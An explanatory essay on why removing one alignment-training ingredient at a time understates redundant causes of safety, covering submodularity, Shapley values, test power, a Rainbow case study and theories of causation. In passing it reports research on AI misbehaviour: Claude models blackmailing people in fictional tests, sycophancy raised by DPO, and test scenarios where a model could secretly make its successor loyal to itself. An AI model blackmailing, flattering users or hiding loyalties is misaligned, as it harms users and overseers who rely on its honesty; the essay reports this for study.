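# Why removing one training ingredient at a time understates redundant causes of alignment success

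## What an ablation of an alignment recipe measures

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system performs without it. *Cross-Model Comparative Loss for Enhancing Neuronal Utility in Language Understanding* (2023) notes that machine-learning researchers took the word from brain surgery. They use ablations to find out which parts of a method matter. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, the method is usually a training recipe, which is the set of datasets, training stages and penalty terms that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Each removable choice in the recipe is an ingredient, and the full recipe includes all of them.

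Suppose a company builds an assistant with three safety measures. It puts examples of refusals into the training data, rewards safe answers over harmful ones in a later stage, and begins every conversation with an instruction to refuse dangerous requests. Testers send the assistant 100 harmful requests and it complies with none. The team then removes the measures one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, and each time the assistant complies with a single request. Because one failure in a hundred could be luck, the team concludes that none of the three measures matters.

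Nobody has tested the assistant with all three measures removed. It might comply with all 100 requests, because in every test the two remaining measures made up for the missing one.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes a base version of Llama 3.1 that was asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

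Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to answer by training it on example responses. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later recipes, used about 10,000 examples for this stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two responses is better, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026), raising the probability of the chosen response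 relative to the rejected one.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a system that optimizes its score too hard can end up producing repeated text or switching languages mid-answer. Most RLHF recipes guard against this with a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

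where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of drift. DPO has its own β, which does the same job. The penalty is no longer universal: according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, many recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents omit it.

Safety data, meaning training data that deals with harmful requests, can enter at more than one stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used an SFT mixture with 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations, then a DPO set with 26,000 safety examples among 270,000 pairs. Both sets of safety examples came from the same three sources, so a team that removed them from one stage would still be training on similar material in the other.

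The last ingredient is the system prompt, text that the operator places before the user's first message. It doesn't change the model itself, and the operator can easily delete it.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how recipes grew from InstructGPT's three steps to 2026 pipelines that train ten or more specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Each added stage is another candidate for ablation and makes it more likely that two ingredients may have the same effect.

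### What counts as success

Ablations often measure refusal of harmful requests by the unsafe rate, the share of responses that a judge (usually another language model) labels unsafe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) point out that this rate depends on the judge, the prompts, the model's running mode and the sampling settings. They tested released versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The final instruction-following model had an unsafe rate of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 9.8% on AILuminate.

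The misalignment rate measures how often a model picks the misaligned action in short scenarios that each offer two possible actions. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 of these scenarios from writings and podcasts on AI safety. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. A model could refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still have a high misalignment rate. Tice and colleagues observe that the safety data in their SFT and DPO stages mostly targets misuse by people, while their scenarios concern deception and power-seeking by the AI.

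Both measures are narrow, and training can change one kind of behaviour without changing related ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in fictional test scenarios. Training on scenarios that resembled the test lowered the measured misalignment rate, but it did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, in which one AI system probes another for bad behaviour. Olmo 3 has a milder version of this problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO more than doubled the rate at which the model agrees with users sycophantically, which a table of refusal rates would not show. So a finding that removing an ingredient made no difference applies only to the behaviour that was measured.

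### Leave-one-out and add-one-in

Write F for the failure rate, whichever one the experimenters have chosen. Two quantities then describe what an ingredient does:

- The leave-one-out effect is F(full recipe without the ingredient) − F(full recipe). It is how much the result worsens when one ingredient goes missing and all the others stay.
- The add-one-in effect is F(recipe with none of the ingredients under study) − F(recipe with this ingredient alone). It is how much the result improves when the ingredient arrives and the others are absent.

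In the opening case, each ingredient has a leave-one-out effect of one percentage point. The team never measured an add-one-in effect, which could be very large. The two effects can differ because leave-one-out tests an ingredient with the others present, while add-one-in tests it without them.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a methods guide for engineers, uses "add-one-in" differently, for a procedure that starts from the baseline and adds components one at a time, keeping each one. Only the first addition gives an add-one-in effect in the sense above, because the effect of each later addition depends on the components already added.

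Olmo 3 shows how much the order of training stages can affect what each one appears to contribute. *Olmo 3* (2025) treats SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning as separate stages, and Latif and colleagues measured the unsafe rate after each. On SORRY-Bench, the base model scored 39.0% and the SFT model 3.0%. DPO raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 3.9%. Because SFT went first, it left only three percentage points for later stages to remove, so comparing each stage with the one before gives SFT all the credit for refusals and makes the later stages look useless or slightly harmful. The Olmo developers also released models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. The one trained to follow instructions had an unsafe rate of 10.3%, far below the base model's. Another, trained on general tasks, reached 55.7%, so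 reinforcement learning does not always lower the rate. These models differ in their data and objectives as well as their stages, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the 10.3% makes it hard to believe that reinforcement learning can contribute nothing to refusals.

Most published ablations report leave-one-out effects or ladders, and one obvious reason is that these require fewer training runs. With ten ingredients, leaving out each in turn takes eleven runs, counting the full recipe, while testing every combination takes 1,024. A single pretraining run in the experiments of Tice and colleagues, on a model small by commercial standards, took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. However, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns that varying one factor at a time cannot detect interactions between factors.

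### Two procedures with one name

Researchers use "ablation" for two different operations. Studies of a network's internal workings mostly disable part of a trained model, such as a layer or a single neuron, and then run the altered model. Ablations of alignment recipes mostly train a model again without some ingredient, because a dataset or a penalty term leaves no single part in the model to disable.

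Disabling part of a trained model can understate what that part does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled individual attention layers (the layers that move information between positions in a text) of a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more, partly replacing what the disabled layer had contributed. Across most of the network, a layer's direct contribution to the answer poorly predicted how much disabling it hurt the answer.

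*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a more recent study, argues that deleting a signal does not switch on the compensation. The study gradually varied the strength of a key signal instead of deleting it, and found later units that already counteract the signal in the intact model. When the signal is weakened, their opposing effect shrinks in proportion, so the output falls by less than the signal's own contribution. The evidence comes mainly from true-or-false questions put to four models, and it may not cover every case of self-repair. Either way, the model's weights stay fixed throughout, so whatever compensates was already in the model.

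Retraining allows much more, because the rest of the training can adapt to the gap. If the company removes the refusal examples from SFT, the model enters preference training still answering harmful requests. The reward model gives those answers low scores, and reinforcement learning has plenty to correct. In the full recipe, the model already refuses by this stage, so there is little to correct. The retrained model may end up refusing almost as often as the original, with reinforcement learning having produced most of the refusals. That is good evidence that the company can manage without the refusal examples, but weak evidence that they had no effect on the model it shipped.

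The two procedures can give very different results for the same component. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared them on networks that label positions along a DNA sequence. Some blocks in these networks are meant to let each position use information from a wider stretch of the sequence. On simulated data, deleting the blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy 8.3 times as much as training a new network without them. On real human genomes, the ratio was 16.1. The blocks also contained normalization layers, which pass a summary of the whole sequence to every position. Deleting the blocks removed some of those layers too, whereas a network trained without the blocks got the same summary from its other layers. When Tian changed the normalization so that it no longer carried the summary, the two procedures gave nearly the same result. These networks are small and very different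 from chat assistants, and the exact ratios will not transfer, but a reader still has to know which procedure produced a number before interpreting it.

System prompts fall between the two. Deleting one from a deployed assistant resembles disabling a part, because the weights have no chance to adapt. But if a developer uses a safety prompt during training and drops it afterwards, as Latif and colleagues did in one of their methods, its influence may survive in the weights.

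### Why the answer matters

Ablations of alignment recipes bear on a broader argument about how AI goes wrong. The classic story, as Garriga-Alonso retells it in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, is that hard optimization on a proxy for human wishes produces a system that values things humans don't. So far, training on human feedback has gone better than that story implies. Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions at Anthropic, including some supervised data and some reinforcement learning prompts, had cut one class of misbehaviour to essentially zero. Leike also stressed that aligning today's models is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what they produce.

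Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment went better because models learn what is good and bad from human text during pretraining, so later training only has to nudge them towards the good. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports this view and another, that progress has been gradual enough for developers to find failures and fix them. One could also credit the safety data, or the KL penalty for stopping the optimization before the proxy fails. Some of the researchers whom Transformer quotes expect present methods to break down once models are far more capable than people. If they are right, part of the success is due to the models' limited capabilities.

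Developers do choose between such explanations in the natural way, by removing or adding ingredients. Kutasov and colleagues started with three hypotheses about why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests: the safety training had accidentally rewarded the behavior, the behavior had carried over from other training, or the safety training had gaps and the models fell back on habits from pretraining. Better safety data helped, as did extra training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The gains survived later reinforcement learning, and the team concluded that the third hypothesis largely explained the behavior.

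Explaining a success by removing ingredients is harder than explaining a failure by adding them. Suppose pretraining on human text and the KL penalty would each be enough to keep a model well-behaved. A group that drops the penalty would see no harm and credit pretraining, while a group that filters the pretraining text would see no harm and credit the penalty. Both experiments would be sound, but each group would have dismissed an ingredient that was enough by itself.

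### Dropping an ingredient and crediting it

The groups in that example have confused two questions. "Can we drop this?" is about what will happen if a developer changes the recipe, while "Did this help cause the success?" is about how a past outcome came about. Statisticians call these effects of causes and causes of effects, and Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that they need different tools. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug faces the first kind of question, but a court deciding whether the drug killed a particular patient faces the second, and a good clinical trial may not settle it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) finds the distinction already in John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that "the effects of causes are far more accessible to our study".

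A leave-one-out effect directly answers the first question, for one recipe and one measure. If the team in the opening case removes the refusal examples to save money, it can expect roughly one extra failure per hundred harmful requests, though this estimate is noisy because the test was so small. The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the refusal examples helped to make the assistant safe.

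Even when an ablation shows that the team can drop an ingredient, it justifies only that one removal. The team tested each removal with the other two ingredients in place. Once it drops the refusal examples, its figures for the reward stage and the written instruction no longer apply to the current recipe, so it must measure both again before it removes anything else.

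## How overlap shrinks the effect of each removal

A little notation makes it possible to say exactly how an ingredient's contribution depends on the rest of the recipe. Let N be the set of all the ingredients under study. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the success rate, in per cent, of a model trained with the ingredients in S and none of the others. Success is 100 minus the failure rate F, so v(N) is the success rate of the full recipe and v(∅) is the success rate with every ingredient under study removed. In this notation, the leave-one-out and add-one-in effects, and a third quantity called the interaction, are:

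- The leave-one-out effect of ingredient i is v(N) − v(N without i).
- The add-one-in effect of i is v({i}) − v(∅).
- The interaction of i and j is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

The interaction between two ingredients is their combined effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It is negative when the ingredients overlap and positive when each makes the other more useful. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, computes the interaction of two components separately for each setting of a third, because the third can change how the first two interact.

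*Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) illustrates this with drinks. Coffee and tea are substitutes because either one will wake you up. Coffee and milk are complements. Lemon and milk do not affect each other's value unless you also have tea, in which case having one makes the other less useful because people don't want both in the same cup.

### Why the effects do not add up to the total

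Redundant causes have diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. An ingredient adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it. In symbols, if A is a subset of B and i is in neither, then

v(A with i) − v(A) ≥ v(B with i) − v(B).

This condition is enough to show that leave-one-out effects understate the total. Number the ingredients from 1 to n in any order and add them one at a time. The gains along the way must sum to the total effect, v(N) − v(∅), because each step starts where the previous one ended. Now look at the gain when ingredient i arrives. The ingredients already present are some of the others, but usually not all of them. By diminishing returns, the gain is at least as large as it would be with all the others present, which is the leave-one-out effect. It is also no larger than it would be with none of them present, which is the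 add-one-in effect. Summing over all the ingredients gives

sum of leave-one-out effects ≤ v(N) − v(∅) ≤ sum of add-one-in effects.

*Deep Submodular Functions* (2017) calls the gap on the right the "surplus", or absolute redundancy, of the set.

For complementary causes, every inequality in the proof reverses. For example, a reward model and the reinforcement learning that uses its scores have no effect without each other. If together they raise success from 0% to 60%, removing either one lowers success by 60 points. The leave-one-out effects then sum to 120 points, twice the total effect, while both add-one-in effects are zero. A reader who treats an ablation table as a division of credit will give these two ingredients too much credit and redundant ingredients too little.

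Real recipes can contain both kinds of pair. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five design changes in a small language model, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. One change, a gate on the attention layers, reduced prediction error by 0.019 nats when added to the plain model. Across the 16 combinations, however, models with the gate did no better on average than models without it. The experiment does not show which of the other changes made the gate unnecessary.

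The larger gains in the same study mostly added up. Among the smaller interactions, a new optimizer called Muon appeared to overlap with a redesign of the attention layers, while extra normalization and expert layers (which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks) appeared to increase each other's benefits. The 16 combinations cannot separate interactions between two changes from interactions among three or more, so these readings assume that the latter are small.

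A team that has already run its ablations can also use the inequality to test for overlap by training one more model, with all the ingredients removed, to measure their total effect. If no ingredients overlapped, the leave-one-out effects would sum to at least that total. If the sum falls short by more than noise can explain, some of the ingredients overlap. A sum that matches the total doesn't rule out overlap, since overlap in one pair can cancel complementarity in another.

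### Three safeguards that each stop 90% of failures

Suppose the assistant complies with every harmful request when it has no safeguards, and each of the three safeguards in the opening case independently stops 90% of the failures that would otherwise get through. This is an idealization, since real safeguards often miss the same requests.

| Safeguards present | Failures per 1,000 requests | Success rate | Gain from the last one added |
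|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0% | |
| One | 100 | 90% | 90 points |
| Two | 10 | 99% | 9 points |
| Three | 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 points |

These figures fit the team's results. With all three measures in place, the team would expect 0.1 failures in 100 requests, and it saw none. With only two in place, it would expect one failure, and it saw one each time.

Each safeguard has a leave-one-out effect of 0.9 points and an add-one-in effect of 90 points. The three leave-one-out effects sum to 2.7 points and the three add-one-in effects to 270, on either side of the true total of 99.9. The interaction between any two safeguards is −81 points when the third is absent and −8.1 when it is present, so the third safeguard hides most of the overlap between the other two. (All of this is in percentage points. Each safeguard cuts failures tenfold whatever else is present, so on a scale of ratios there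 is no interaction at all.)

Suppose the team treats the three small effects as zero and drops all three safeguards. The leave-one-out effects add up to a loss of only 2.7 percentage points, but the assistant goes from failing on one request in 1,000 to failing on all of them.

This can happen even when everyone is careful. Three groups could each own one safeguard, run a sound ablation of it against the current recipe, and then all remove their safeguards in the same release. If they instead removed the safeguards one at a time and measured again after each removal, the second removal would cause a 9-point drop, and they would probably stop there.

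### Credit that depends on the order

Adding the safeguards to the recipe one at a time would also produce the numbers in the last column of the table. The first safeguard would get credit for 90 points, the second for 9 and the third for 0.9, although all three are equally effective. If they were added in reverse order, the third would get 90 points and the first 0.9. The stage-by-stage comparison of Olmo 3 has the same problem.

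One way to remove the dependence on order is to average over all the orders. The result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. List every order in which the ingredients could arrive, record how much success rises when ingredient i arrives in each, and take the mean. Three safeguards can arrive in six orders. A given safeguard comes first in two of them, second in two and third in two, so its Shapley value is

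(90 + 9 + 0.9) / 3 = 33.3 points.

The three values sum to 99.9, the total effect. Shapley values always sum to the total because the gains within each order do. Leave-one-out and add-one-in effects need not sum to it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes them as extreme relatives of the Shapley value, since each puts all its weight on a single comparison.

A redundant ingredient has a positive Shapley value even if its leave-one-out effect is exactly zero, whereas an inert ingredient has a Shapley value of zero because it adds nothing, whatever order the ingredients are added in. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes two parts of a network that play the same critical role when only one is needed. Leave-one-out assigns zero to both, while the Shapley value gives them equal, positive credit.

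*ModelLens* (2026), a study of how to predict which AI model will suit a task, found this kind of overlap. Its predictor used each candidate model's name and a written description of the model. Either was informative by itself, but adding the other helped much less, presumably because both identify the same model. This overlap was visible in the Shapley values but not in the leave-one-out results.

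The same thing happens with training examples. Suppose any one of m examples is enough to teach the model to handle one kind of request. Removing a single example then changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that each example's Shapley value is the benefit of handling that kind of request divided by m. An example can therefore have a tiny Shapley value because it has many near-copies, and a developer who deleted every low-valued example could delete the whole group.

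The Shapley value is also limited as a guide to action. It assigns 33.3 points to each of the three safeguards, but nothing the team can do to them will change success by that amount. Removing one lowers success by 0.9 points, removing two lowers it by 9.9, and removing all three lowers it by 99.9.

The Shapley value also doesn't distinguish overlap from complementarity. Two ingredients each get a value of 50 whether either is enough for full success or both are necessary. The team can safely drop one in the first case, but dropping either in the second reduces success to zero. To distinguish the cases, a team needs the success rates of the separate combinations, all of which it must measure anyway to compute exact Shapley values.

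### Why 500 prompts can miss the effect

The success rates so far have been exact. In practice, a team estimates them from a sample of test prompts and needs more prompts to detect a smaller effect.

Suppose the team tests the full recipe and one ablated recipe on the same 500 harmful requests. It should expect an average of 0.5 failures from the full recipe and 5 from the ablated one. If we assume, in the team's favour, that removing a safeguard only ever adds failures, the team is looking for about 4.5 extra failures.

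The team needs at least six extra failures to meet the usual 5% standard for a significant difference. If the safeguard made no difference, then whenever the two models disagreed on a prompt, either one would be equally likely to have failed. The same model would fail in all of five disagreements 6.25% of the time, and in all of six 3.1% of the time. When the team expects 4.5 extra failures, it will see six or more only about 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, it will report no significant difference, even though removing the safeguard has multiplied the failure rate by ten.

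Statisticians call that 30% the power of the test. The usual target is 80%, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts this requires:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the difference per prompt) / δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard and 0.84 to the 80% target, and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. For the safeguards, δ is 0.009 and the variance is about 0.0089, so the team needs about 860 prompts.

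That figure assumes the prompts are independent. Miller found that when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, the true margin of error can be three times the naive one. A test set made of many rewordings of a few dozen requests would have the same problem.

Low power also distorts the effects a team does detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that significant differences in small samples tend to exaggerate the true difference. In the safeguard test, a result needs six extra failures in 500, or 1.2 percentage points, to be significant, so any significant estimate will be at least a third too high. A set of ablations on 500 prompts could therefore show a clear effect for one safeguard and none for two others, even when all three are identical.

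Such mistakes are easy to make because published comparisons often lack error bars. *evalci* (2026) presents software for adding them. Its re-analysis of a public comparison of several models found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

Two models trained on the same recipe with different random seeds will differ somewhat, and using more prompts doesn't remove this variation. A team that trains each ablated model only once can't tell the variation from the effect of removing the ingredient. Sengupta first used a standard shortcut to estimate the noise from single runs, and only the three largest of the five changes stood out. Repeated runs showed that the noise was about a sixth of that estimate, and the benefit of extra normalization became clear.

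With a million prompts and many training runs, the team would learn that each leave-one-out effect is very close to 0.9 points, but not that each safeguard can stop 90% of failures alone. To learn that, it must test a recipe with more than one safeguard missing, which takes very few prompts. If all three were missing, the first twenty requests would produce twenty failures.

### Double Q-learning in the Rainbow agent

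Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem before chat assistants existed. In the mid-2010s, DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. It estimates how many points each possible action will eventually earn and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimates contain errors, and the highest one is often highest because its error happens to be positive. DQN also learns from its own estimates of later positions, so these overestimates spread and its estimates become too high overall.

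Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the best action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) found that adding it to DQN made the estimates more accurate and improved play.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined double Q-learning with five other improvements to DQN. It reported each agent's median score over 57 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the average human expert. DQN scored 79%, DQN with double Q-learning scored 117%, and the full Rainbow agent scored 223%. The first two scores came from earlier papers with different settings, so the 38-point gap between them is only a rough estimate of the effect of adding double Q-learning alone to DQN.

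The researchers then removed each of Rainbow's six improvements in turn. The median score fell sharply without prioritized replay, which makes the agent revisit the experiences it has most to learn from, and without multi-step learning, which looks several moves ahead when updating an estimate. Removing double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation of action values, made little difference to the median. A reader who saw only these ablations could easily conclude that overestimation had never been much of a problem.

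To find out why, Hessel and colleagues compared the agents' predictions with the points they actually earned. Another of the six improvements, distributional learning, predicts a range of possible outcomes, and Rainbow limited that range to between −10 and +10. The true totals were often above 10, so the agent would underestimate them with or without double Q-learning. The team hypothesized that this limit counteracted the overestimation that double Q-learning was meant to correct. If so, distributional learning served the same purpose as double Q-learning, as a side effect of the range chosen for its predictions.

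Overlap may not be the only reason a removal has a small average effect, because effects can also cancel across tests. Removing double Q-learning helped in some games and hurt in others, which a median can hide. Dueling networks, another of the six ingredients, also had mixed effects. They seemed to help in games where the agent was already better than people and to hurt in games where it was much worse.

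In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) later ran both kinds of experiment on smaller games, adding each improvement to DQN and removing each from Rainbow. They agreed that the full combination was best overall, but distributional learning, which had clearly helped in the original ablations, sometimes hurt performance, both when added alone and within Rainbow. They also calculated that the original evidence for Rainbow took about 34,200 hours of processor time, which helps explain why Hessel and colleagues did not test every combination of the six improvements.

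The ablation also tested only one version of double Q-learning. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, note that the version in DQN trains a single set of estimates and uses an older copy of it as the second set, so the two tend to make the same errors. When they trained two sets, the agent scored 31% higher than DQN with the single-set version and did better in 47 of the 57 games. They left open how well this would work alongside Rainbow's other improvements.

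Hessel and colleagues warned that double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range of predictions. If a developer dropped it because of the ablation and later raised the limit of 10 on predictions for an unrelated reason, the old overestimation could return.

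## Overdetermination and preemption in theories of causation

In a leave-one-out experiment, an ingredient counts as a cause only if removing it makes the result worse. Lawyers use the same standard and call it the but-for test. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another where, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". *Causation* (Lewis, 1973) developed this remark into a theory, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second.

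Lewis thought that counterfactual dependence was enough for causation, so if removing a training ingredient makes an assistant unsafe, that ingredient was a cause of its safety. But he didn't think dependence was necessary, because a cause can produce an effect that would have happened anyway. An ingredient may therefore have caused an assistant's safety even if the assistant would have been safe without it, and philosophers have spent fifty years trying to specify when this is the case.

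### Two rocks and one bottle

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy aim rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, and either rock would shatter the bottle. Three versions of the story cause trouble for the but-for test:

- In overdetermination, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment.
- In early preemption, Billy is ready to throw but puts his rock down when he sees Suzy throw.
- In late preemption, both throw, but Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle had been.

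In every version, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so the test doesn't count her throw as a cause. This is clearly the wrong answer for both kinds of preemption, since her rock broke the bottle. The right answer is less clear for overdetermination, and Lewis left such cases out of his theory because he lacked "firm naive opinions" about them.

The company's three safeguards fail the but-for test in the same way. If each safeguard alone was enough to stop a particular harmful request, the assistant would still have refused it with any one of them missing. By this test, none of the three caused the refusal.

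Whether the safeguards are a case of overdetermination or preemption depends on how they work. The instruction in the system prompt and the habits learned in training are both present when the request arrives, which resembles overdetermination, as when two rocks hit a target at the same time. The refusal examples and the reward stage, however, come one after the other. If the examples have already taught the model to refuse, they preempt the reward stage, which has little left to correct.

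### Lewis's repairs

Lewis dealt with early preemption by defining causation as a chain of events in which each depends on the one before it. The first event counts as a cause of the last even if the last does not depend on it directly. Suzy's rock would not have been in mid-air without her throw, and by then Billy has put his own rock down, so the shattering depends on her rock's flight. No such chain leads from Billy to the shattering.

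Chains of dependence identify the preempting cause only when the backup is cut off early, so they fail in cases of late preemption. While Suzy's rock is in the air, Billy's is too, so the shattering never depends on what her rock is doing. The refusal examples raise the same problem because the later reward stage still runs. If the model had somehow lost its refusals after SFT, that stage would have restored them, so the final refusals do not depend on the model having refused at the end of SFT.

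Chains also produce causes that few people would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes philosopher Ned Hall's case of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking let the hiker walk on, so by Lewis's definition the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. Similarly, if a careless dataset teaches a model to comply with harmful requests and the reward stage trains this out, a chain leads from the careless dataset to the safe assistant.

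In 1986 Lewis tentatively proposed comparing Suzy's throw with an identical throw when Billy is absent, where the shattering does depend on the throw. Since the process from throw to shattering is the same in both cases, Lewis counted Suzy's throw as a cause in both. The training equivalent is an add-one-in experiment that also requires the ingredient to work the same way alone as it does in the full recipe. Lewis came to doubt this proposal because of cases where one cause overrules another. If a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", the soldiers obey the major, who outranks the sergeant. But the sergeant's shout may go through the same process as it would if the major were silent, so it would count as a cause too.

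Lewis's last version, from 2000, replaced dependence with influence. One event influences another if modest changes to the first would change whether, when or how the second happens. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas a similar change to Billy's throw would have made no difference. A team could apply this standard by rewording the refusal examples. If the assistant then words its refusals differently, the examples influence them.

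Defining causation as influence counts too many events as causes. Billy could have thrown early enough to beat Suzy, so his throw would count as a cause too unless Lewis excluded changes that are too large, and it is unclear how to measure their size. Some events also influence an outcome without causing it. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affects when and how the forest burns, but it would be odd to call it a cause of the fire. Likewise, a dataset that teaches a model to write short paragraphs affects its refusals without being a reason that it refuses.

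### Necessary parts of sufficient conditions

Other theories begin with what is enough to produce the effect. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient (INUS) for the effect. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test for courts, the "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS) test. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) understands an event to pass this test if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the effect but would not have been sufficient without it.

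The refusal examples fit Mackie's definition. They are insufficient alone, because they need a pretrained model that can learn from them. Together with that model they are sufficient, and they are a necessary part of the combination because the model alone is not enough. The combination is unnecessary, because another safeguard would have produced the refusal without it. The same reasoning applies to the reward stage and the system prompt, so all three count as causes of the refusal, which seems right for a case of overdetermination.

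Preemption is harder for the NESS test to handle. Halpern discusses a case from Wright in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem sufficient for death, and drinking the tea without the poison is not, so the poisoning appears to pass the test. Wright replied that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and drinking are sufficient without this condition, because anyone who drinks the poison will die, either from the poison or from something faster. In his view, the NESS test needs a proper definition of "sufficient".

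If the refusal examples left the reward stage nothing to correct, the reward stage was preempted, like the poison. It seems to pass the NESS test because it was sufficient, although it taught the model nothing about refusing. A developer who wants to know what could keep the assistant safe might count it as a cause, but that would misdescribe what happened in the training run.

### Holding other variables in place

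The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles many of these cases. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. For late preemption, the equations are:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

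An event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. First, both the event and the outcome must have happened. Second, it must be possible to hold other variables fixed so that changing the event would change the outcome. Third, the event must contain nothing superfluous, which stops "Suzy threw and sneezed" from counting as a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's versions of the definition differ in the values at which we may hold the other variables fixed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the strictest version, which allows only the values the variables actually had. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because there is no actual fact we can hold fixed that would make the outcome depend on it.

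If the refusal examples correspond to Suzy's throw and the reward stage to Billy's, the refusal examples are the cause under this definition. To show this by the same definition, the team would have to remove the examples while preventing the reward stage from teaching anything it did not teach in the full recipe. An ordinary ablation lets the reward stage respond to their absence, just as removing Suzy's throw lets Billy's rock hit.

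*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies the same idea to automated decisions. A lender denies Alice a loan because she is a woman, without running the credit check she would have failed. Changing her gender alone would not have got her the loan. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a check, the denial depends on her gender.

The versions treat overdetermination differently. The 2001 and 2005 versions let us set the other variables, within limits, to values they did not actually have. We can switch off two safeguards and find that the third makes the difference, so each safeguard is a cause. In the 2015 version, the other two must stay on, so the cause is all three together and each safeguard is only part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense, so the practical difference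 is small.

Imagining other values for the variables can also give a factor too much credit. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote into a coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the earlier versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have mattered had there been poison. Under the 2015 version, it is still part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. A safety measure against a kind of deception that a model isn't capable of would be like the antidote. Removing it would change nothing, even if there were no backup.

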